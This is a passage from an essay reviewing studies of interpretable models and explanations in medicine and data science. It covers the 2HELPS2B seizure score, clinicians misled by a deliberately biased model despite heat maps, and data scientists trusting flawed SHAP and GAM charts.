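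They also give reasonableness a role in choosing a model. In their invented example, a physician building a seizure score gets a first version with one feature, finds it unreasonable and asks for a model that depends heavily on age. The software then searches for one among models of similar accuracy. As with Fürnkranz and colleagues' tidier rules, the physician is choosing the model itself. The physician's expectations can still be wrong, since the real seizure score, 2HELPS2B, does not use age.

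A faithful explanation also doesn't make a model safe. The rule about asthma and pneumonia accurately described a dangerous model, and in the apartment experiments, people who could see the model's exact formula were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes.

### Sparsity or any usable score

The hospital studies compare care with and without 2HELPS2B. They don't include a longer model, so they can't show that 2HELPS2B's shortness made the difference. Before the change in Texas, many of the doctors ordering EEGs were not epilepsy specialists and had to interpret a technical report. Afterwards, the report also gave a seizure risk and a recommended number of hours of monitoring. A computer could have produced the same two figures using a model with 60 features, and monitoring might have fallen just as much.

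Shortness probably helped in other ways. The North Carolina teams at first passed on the score verbally, which would be hard with 60 features. Specialists can also check a colleague's total in a few seconds. These are reasons to expect a benefit from sparsity, but they don't measure whether there was one.

A hospital could measure how much the list of items helps by randomly assigning reports to show the recommended hours of monitoring alone, with the six items, or with a longer list from an equally accurate model. If all three shortened monitoring equally, the benefit would come from having a recommendation. The trial should also include cases where the recommendation is wrong for reasons outside the model, such as an EEG ordered after a cardiac arrest, because seeing the items might help a doctor notice what they leave out. Rudin makes a similar point about COMPAS, which does not consider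 how serious the current crime was. A judge could notice that omission from a short list of items but not from a single number.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) varied the explanation while keeping the model fixed to find out whether explanations help clinicians resist a biased model. The American medical regulator had issued guidance asking developers to make a model's logic open to review, in the hope that clinicians would catch its errors.

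The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each assessed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The cases included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed the first two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. For the next six, they also saw predictions, which came from a standard model in three cases and a deliberately biased model in the other three. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

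| Change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps reduced the loss of accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The study therefore doesn't rule out that the maps helped, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

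One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, gives an example where the explanation map highlights bones outside the lungs, and bone density is a sign of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the maps to be obviously wrong and was surprised that clinicians kept relying on the predictions.

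In the husky experiment, by contrast, highlighting the snow reduced trust in the classifier. Those participants were judging the classifier, whereas Jabbour's clinicians, like the people who judged meals for Buçinca and colleagues, could make their decisions without studying the explanation. The clinicians also had a less direct cue than snow in a picture, because they had to work out from the highlighted bones that the model was estimating age. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of Jabbour's participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, so many had no reason to look for such a problem.

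The study used a web survey with written cases, and the clinicians had a median age of 34. A radiologist might have understood the maps better, and a doctor with a real patient could have ordered another test.

### Other tests with clinicians

Heat maps also added little in a study of neurosurgeons. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes the study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps as well, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because everyone saw the conditions in the same order, even that small gain could have come from looking at the scans again.

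The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated GradCAM maps highly for understandability and trust. Such maps did not protect the clinicians in Jabbour's study from a biased model, so high ratings are a poor reason to expect that protection.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct. Anyone who became more willing to accept the advice would have become more accurate, whether or not the explanation helped them judge it. A trial needs to include some wrong advice to show whether explanations improve people's judgement or just make them more likely to accept advice.

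These results concern particular images and diagnoses and may not apply to credit officers or engineers. A credit officer may have to give an applicant a reason for a refusal, so an explanation could be valuable even if it doesn't change the decision. An engineer can often test a suspected fault directly. The heat map studies also provide little evidence about sparse scores, which show each item used.

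### Data scientists and their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six had a generalized additive model (GAM), which can be read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other five had a more complicated model with SHAP explanations.

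The researchers planted common faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned this. Participants noticed 2.5 of the study's six problems on average, but their average confidence that the explanations were reasonable was 5.0 out of 7.

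Some participants invented reasons for what they saw or took the chart as proof. One ran a separate check and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" The check used the same faulty data, so it was bound to give the same result. The explanation probably described the model correctly, but the participant needed to ask whether what the model had learned was true.

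Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw normal charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The two groups did not differ significantly in how reasonable they found the explanations. One participant with rearranged charts wrote that the factors behind a high income made "actual sense".

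People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it. Across all conditions, only 18.3% rated the model's readiness low and 14.2% were neutral. Many relied on intuition or on the fact that the charts existed, and in the earlier sessions some had trusted the tools because they were popular.

The results for the GAM give some support to Rudin's preference for models that need no separate explanation. People read its charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's, and they were more sceptical of the model when the charts were false. However, the two tools also drew their charts differently, which may explain some of the difference. GAM users were also no less willing to deploy the model, so being able to read an explanation did not ensure that people acted on what was wrong with it.

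Experience seemed to help. People who had used machine learning for longer, and those who read the charts more accurately, gave lower readiness ratings, while people who found the explanations more reasonable gave higher ones. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses, and the correlations can't show that training would make people more careful. The survey also prevented participants from exploring the data themselves, as a careful data scientist normally would after seeing a strange result.
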